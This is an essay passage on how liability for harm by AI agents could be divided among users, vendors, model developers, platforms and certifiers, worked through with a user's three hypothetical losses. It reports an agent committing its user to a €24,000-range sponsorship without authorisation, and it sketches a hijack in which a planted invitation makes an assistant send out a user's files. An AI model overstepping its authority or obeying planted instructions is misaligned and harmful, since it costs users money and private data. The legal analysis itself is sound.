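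The same rule could apply to the model developer, which usually has more money. But in variant A the developer would then pay for a customer's dishonesty, which it can hardly detect from the requests it receives. It would have to inspect everything its customers do or charge the honest ones more. It seems better to make the vendor strictly liable and the developer liable for defects in the model. The EU's product liability directive already works roughly this way for the losses it covers.

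*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes strict liability only for "autonomous drift", when an agent pursues an aim that its user never gave it. Ordinary fault rules would apply when an agent pursues the user's aim by unauthorised means. Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay that amount, and ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

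The sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's aim, so it was not drift under Yao's test. He asked for a result and left the method to the agent, much as a client does with an independent contractor, so he would not automatically be liable for the sponsorship. A court would ask whether the companies behind the agent had set a spending cap or required confirmation. If he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, he would share the fault.

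The payment to the wrong Marta would be treated the same way, and the vendor would be at fault if it allowed the €800 payment without asking for confirmation. In variant B, no step in the record would connect sending the files with anything Ana wanted. That looks like drift, so the company that built the assistant would be strictly liable. Yao mostly refers to a single "developer", which leaves open how liability would be divided between the agent vendor and the model developer.

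The test also gives users a reason to keep their instructions vague, because a user who states only a goal controls none of the means and so bears less responsibility than one who specifies each step. Kolt warned about a similar incentive, although here the victim still has a company to sue.

### Making each act traceable

A court can divide the blame only if it knows which agent acted and for whom. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. A later paper, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), explains that cancelling tokens is not enough when a planted instruction makes an assistant misbehave at several services, because each service can cancel only its own token and the assistant can carry on at the others. With a shared identifier, the services can all report the same assistant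 to its vendor, which can shut it down everywhere.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares linking an agent to a legal person with putting a number plate on a car. An intermediary could hold the name privately and disclose it when somebody has a legal claim. Ana's contacts would benefit, since they may not know which company had their messages.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) would add the limits of the agent's authority. The user issues a digital credential that identifies her, the agent and what it may do, and a service checks the credential before acting on a request. She could write the limits in ordinary language, have a model translate them into exact rules, and approve the result. Ordinary software then enforces the rules, so they hold even if a stranger tricks the agent. A rule against sending files to new addresses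 would stop the theft in variant B. *AI Identity* describes a related principle that each handover from one agent to another may narrow the permissions but never widen them.

Such credentials could change who wins in court. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal may be bound by acts that an outsider reasonably believed she had authorised. South and colleagues argue that outsiders would rely less on appearances if they could verify an agent's authority. But this could sometimes weaken Ana's case. If her credential allows payments of up to €1,000 to anyone on her list, her bank has good evidence that the assistant was allowed to pay the wrong Marta.

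Companies are already building parts of this. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes two examples. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate an agent. A signed mandate can prove that Ana approved an account number, but not that she knew whose account it was.

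Traceability also creates risks. South and colleagues acknowledge that an identity provider involved in every login can track an agent across services. If Google were the provider, it could learn which services its rivals' customers use, unless the system disguised those customers' identities. Attackers might also pass off their own agent as somebody else's, so *IDs for AI Systems* warns against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to tell whether these schemes would work at scale.

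Even a perfect record does not determine who pays for the loss. In variant A, it would correctly show that an assistant read Ana's mail and that she had authorised that assistant.

### Finding fault in the design

Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang's *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) observes that the law can usually allocate responsibility if the user closely controls an AI's output or the manufacturer can foresee how people will use it. Agents reduce both the user's control and the manufacturer's ability to foresee use. Their *Operational Agency* (2026) responds by treating an agent's design as evidence about the people behind it.

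Under one proposal, a court would infer intent from the goal that the makers gave the system and foresight from what the system itself could predict. A developer whose own logs contained a warning about a danger could not claim it was unforeseeable. The court would judge care by the quality of the safeguards. It would then draw a graph of the people, companies and programs involved, with arrows between them for commands and design choices, and rate each arrow as heavy, moderate or light. Programs would appear on the graph but could not be liable, so the blame would pass through them to people and companies.

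Most of the blame falls on the user if they deliberately defeat robust safeguards, and on the developer if weak safeguards fail predictably after an innocent request. Ana is an innocent user in variant B, and her vendor would be too if the developer had misled it about a weak model. The method may be most useful in variant A, because code that builds profiles of customers' contacts is good evidence of what the vendor intended, whatever the vendor promised in its privacy policy.

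A court that rates the vendor's arrow as "heavy" and the developer's as "moderate" still has to turn those ratings into percentages, say 70/30 or 60/40. Mukherjee and Chang also find nobody at fault for harm that was truly unforeseeable, which leaves the loss with the victim. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about American negligence law, takes a stricter view, under which developers could not escape liability merely because the harm came about in a novel or obscure way.

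Another weakness is that a developer's own risk records become the best evidence against it, which gives it a reason to keep fewer of them. Yao has a good answer, which is to require the company that controls the logging to keep tamper-evident records and let a court hold any gaps against it. But a complete log of what Ana's assistant read is also another copy of her friends' mail.

### Certified delegation and its missing party

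*Delegation Rights*, by Yukun Zhang and Kemu Xu, is mainly about who may refuse an agent. In their economic model, a user, an agent vendor and a platform all invest before they know how they will share the gains. If the platform can shut agents out at will, users and vendors invest too little, because the platform can demand a share of the gains after they have invested. If users can admit any agent they like, vendors spend too little on safety, because part of the harm falls on others. Zhang and Xu therefore prefer certified delegation, under which an agent that meets a set standard gets protected access and the platform may refuse the rest. Their simulations support this, but they are only illustrative and use parameters Zhang and Xu chose.

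Zhang and Xu suggest a "possible allocation" separately from the model, which does not produce a liability rule. Their principle is that responsibility should fall on the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk.

| Party | What it would be responsible for |
|---|---|
| Agent vendor | Acting outside its authority, unsafe automation under its control, privacy breaches by the agent, missing logs, misleading claims of compliance |
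| Platform operator | Arbitrary exclusion of certified agents, favouring its own products in the name of security, refusing without logged reasons, negligent authentication or interface security |
| Account holder | Intentionally admitting a malicious agent, misusing a compliant one, knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Independent certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt review, unmanaged conflicts of interest, failure to update standards after known risks or to follow its published procedures |
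| Model developer | No entry |

The model developer is probably missing because the economic model has only three players. This omission matters most in variant B. The vendor is responsible for unsafe automation "under its control", but it does not control how the developer trained the model. Zhang and Xu's principle would justify making the developer responsible for resisting known attacks, disclosing weaknesses and warning vendors before it changes a model.

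The certifier is responsible for its review only if the review was grossly negligent or corrupt, whereas the platform is responsible for ordinary negligence in its own security. A certifier that followed its published procedures and kept its standards current might therefore pay nothing for a test that was careless but not grossly negligent.

Zhang and Xu's proposal favors users more than Burgess's does. Burgess would also require the vendor to protect its users from harm and resolve any problems involving third parties, but a user who accepts the terms would become responsible for using the service safely, except for serious bugs. Ana would have to argue that confusing two Martas was a serious bug.

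### The cheapest precaution, in numbers

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on the least-cost avoider, the party that can avoid it at the lowest cost. In an invented example, a hijacking that causes €1,000,000 of harm has a 2% chance of happening each year. The vendor could cut that chance to 0.5% by adding a confirmation step for €5,000. Google could cut it from 2% to 1% by filtering malicious invitations for €12,000.

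| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Vendor | €5,000 | €5,000 | €10,000 |
| Google | €12,000 | €10,000 | €22,000 |

The vendor should bear the loss, because it would then spend €5,000 on care to prevent €15,000 of harm, saving €10,000. If Google had to bear the loss, it would not install the filter, which costs €12,000 and would prevent only €10,000 of harm. Mukherjee and Chang judge safeguards by a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The formula gives the same answer here, since only the vendor's precaution meets that condition.

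The answer can change if one filter protects the users of many assistants. Suppose ten vendors face the same risk and all add the confirmation step. The filter then costs €1,200 per assistant. If it halves the remaining risk, it prevents €2,500 of harm per assistant, so both Google and the vendors should take care.

The argument also assumes that the vendor can pay. A vendor that owns only €200,000 cannot lose more than that. Without care, it expects to pay €4,000 (2% of €200,000). With care, it expects to pay €6,000 (€5,000 for the confirmation step plus 0.5% of €200,000). It therefore takes no care, and if the hijacking happens, €800,000 of the victims' losses go unpaid. Care is worthwhile only for a vendor with more than about €333,000 to lose. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

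Strict liability makes the problem slightly worse than negligence does. Under strict liability, a vendor with €300,000 would skip the €5,000 confirmation step, since it expects to pay €6,000 without the step and €6,500 with it. Under a negligence rule, this vendor would choose the step because careful vendors owe nothing. The vendor with €200,000 would skip it under either rule.

### Where the missing €800,000 could come from

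Compulsory insurance is the most familiar remedy, and EU payment law already requires payment services to carry insurance or an equivalent guarantee. Ignoring the insurer's own costs, full cover would cost a careless vendor €20,000 a year and a careful one €5,000. If the insurer checks for the confirmation step, the vendor adds it and pays €10,000 in total for the step and the premium. The insurance has to be compulsory because a vendor that neither insures nor takes care pays only €4,000.

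If the insurer cannot tell careful vendors from careless ones, it charges them all the same premium and gives them no reason to take care. It could give the vendor a reason by making it pay the first part of any claim, but that part would have to exceed €333,000, which is more than the vendor owns. Insurers can test software, although an attacker may find a weakness the month after the test. Liability policies usually exclude deliberate harm, so Ana's contacts might get nothing in variant A unless the law required the insurer to pay them first and then seek repayment from the vendor.

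*The Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes that insurers pay first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including auditors. Its plan starts by making an agent's creator or operator fully liable, then moves gradually towards insurance and collateral that agents post in cryptocurrency. Agents with poor records would have to post more.

A bond, money set aside for victims in advance, can also cover deliberate misuse. But if the vendor funds it from its own €200,000, its incentives don't change, because it could already lose that money. To change them, the bond has to include new money, for example from investors. Another €140,000 would be just enough to make care worthwhile for the vendor, but victims would still be €660,000 short. A bond for the full million would cover their whole loss but exclude most small vendors, which works against the access order's purpose of letting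 competitors in.

A compensation fund would cover losses that insolvent vendors cannot pay. EU countries already have funds for people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers, and a similar fund could help Ana in variant B even if nobody finds the stranger. But such a fund would give vendors little incentive to take care. If 100 vendors like this one paid equal levies, a vendor that took care would save the fund €12,000 a year in expected payments, but its own levy would fall by only €120. The fund could charge riskier vendors more, but then it would need the same information as an insurer.

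A legislature could also make Google pay the missing €800,000. Google's expected cost would then be €16,000 a year, and its own filter would raise that to €20,000, with €12,000 for the filter and €8,000 in remaining liability. The vendor's €5,000 confirmation step would reduce Google's expected liability to €4,000, so Google would want to insist on it, or even pay for it.

A platform that chooses its partners can refuse vendors that lack the confirmation step. Under the Android order, Google might be able to require the step for features that need a certificate, but not for other features. If Google had fallback liability for those other features, it could reduce its expected loss only by paying for a rival's security or by obstructing the rival. A law that makes Google the payer of last resort should therefore also let it set reasonable safety conditions.

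### Rules for a platform that may not refuse

A safe harbour would free a platform operator from liability for an agent's later misconduct if the operator had carried out a fixed list of checks. Suppose Google can verify the vendor's confirmation step for €1,000. It would do so to escape an expected liability of €16,000, and the total cost would fall from €20,000 to €11,000. Rival vendors would also know in advance what Google could ask of them.

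Under a safe harbour, Google might do only what is on the list. If the list requires tests with a hundred fixed malicious invitations, Google might send only those, while attackers keep rewriting theirs. The protection should therefore end if Google has credible evidence of abuse and fails to act on it. Mukherjee and Chang propose a looser version for developers, in which following recognised risk standards creates a strong presumption of reasonable care but is not conclusive. A safe harbour also shields the richest defendant from liability, so victims would need an insured vendor or a fund to compensate them.

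Tiered access would make the checks stricter as the risk rises. *Delegation Rights* would require only light checks for comparing products and basic summaries, and stronger ones for sending messages and making payments. Irreversible transfers and the deletion of important data would also need a separate confirmation from the user. This works well for variants B and C, where the assistant does something harmful, but badly for variant A, because a vendor can get everything it needs to build a profile by summarising Ana's inbox. But Zhang and Xu want stronger standards where agents handle private communications, so reading mail should be in a high tier even if the assistant never sends any.

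They also compare who could run the tests. A platform knows its own system best but may want to keep rivals out, and a government agency is more neutral but slow. When the platform competes with the vendors, they favour independent auditors under public oversight. But independent auditors can still be careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices but often skipped the checks it claimed to make. If vendors pay the auditors, it would be better to hold auditors liable for ordinary negligence than only for gross negligence.

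A platform that is liable for admitting dangerous assistants could also be made liable for refusing safe ones, which would balance its incentives. Suppose Google owes €1,000,000 if it admits a dangerous assistant and nothing if it refuses a safe one. It will refuse whenever it has any doubt. If it also owes €50,000 for refusing a safe one, it will expect to save money by refusing only when it thinks the chance of danger is above about 4.8%. The right amount would be what the vendor and its users lose from the refusal, which a court would find hard to estimate. If the amount is too high, Google will admit assistants that it has good reason to refuse. The DMA's large fines may already push it to do so, and they do not compensate the excluded vendor.

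Procedural rules can reduce the number of such cases. *Delegation Rights* proposes letting platforms suspend an agent's access in an emergency, provided that the suspension has a time limit, the platform logs its technical reasons, and the vendor gets a chance to repair the fault and appeal. Google could then stop a suspected hijacking the same day without first proving its case.

### Ana's three variants under each proposal

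| Proposal | A: the vendor sells profiles | B: an invitation hijacks the assistant | C: €800 goes to the wrong Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties modelled on agency law | The vendor pays for its disloyalty | The company that could have prevented the theft and can afford to pay, which may not be the same one | The vendor pays because its assistant should have asked |
| Strict liability for the vendor | The vendor pays | The vendor pays, even if it was careful | The vendor pays |
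| Identity and authenticated delegation | The record identifies the vendor but does not reveal the sale | The record shows which assistant sent the files | The record shows what Ana approved |
| Operational Agency | The vendor pays, and its code helps to prove intent | The vendor and developer pay according to their safeguards | The vendor pays if the mix-up was foreseeable |
| Certified delegation | The vendor pays | The vendor pays, and Google or the certifier may share the loss if it was at fault | The vendor pays, unless Ana overrode a required warning |
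| Fallback liability for the platform | Google pays what the vendor cannot | Google pays what the vendor cannot | Google pays what the vendor cannot |
| Safe harbour for the platform | Google pays nothing unless it ignored evidence | Google pays nothing if it ran the checks and acted on warnings | Google pays nothing |

The €800 loss in Variant C is too small for most of these proposals, because nobody will hire an expert to draw a causal graph over that amount. A quick refund like the one in EU payment law would help Ana more than a better theory of fault.

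The proposals differ most on variant B when the vendor, the developer and Google all took reasonable care but a new kind of attack still succeeded. Under the fault-based proposals Ana bears the loss, under strict liability the vendor does, and a fund would spread it across all vendors. Strict liability backed by compulsory insurance seems fairer than leaving the loss with Ana, who could neither have prevented the attack nor easily have insured against it. In the worked example, the risk that remains after the vendor takes care costs €5,000 a year. A vendor with 10,000 customers could cover that by charging each customer 50 cents more a year.
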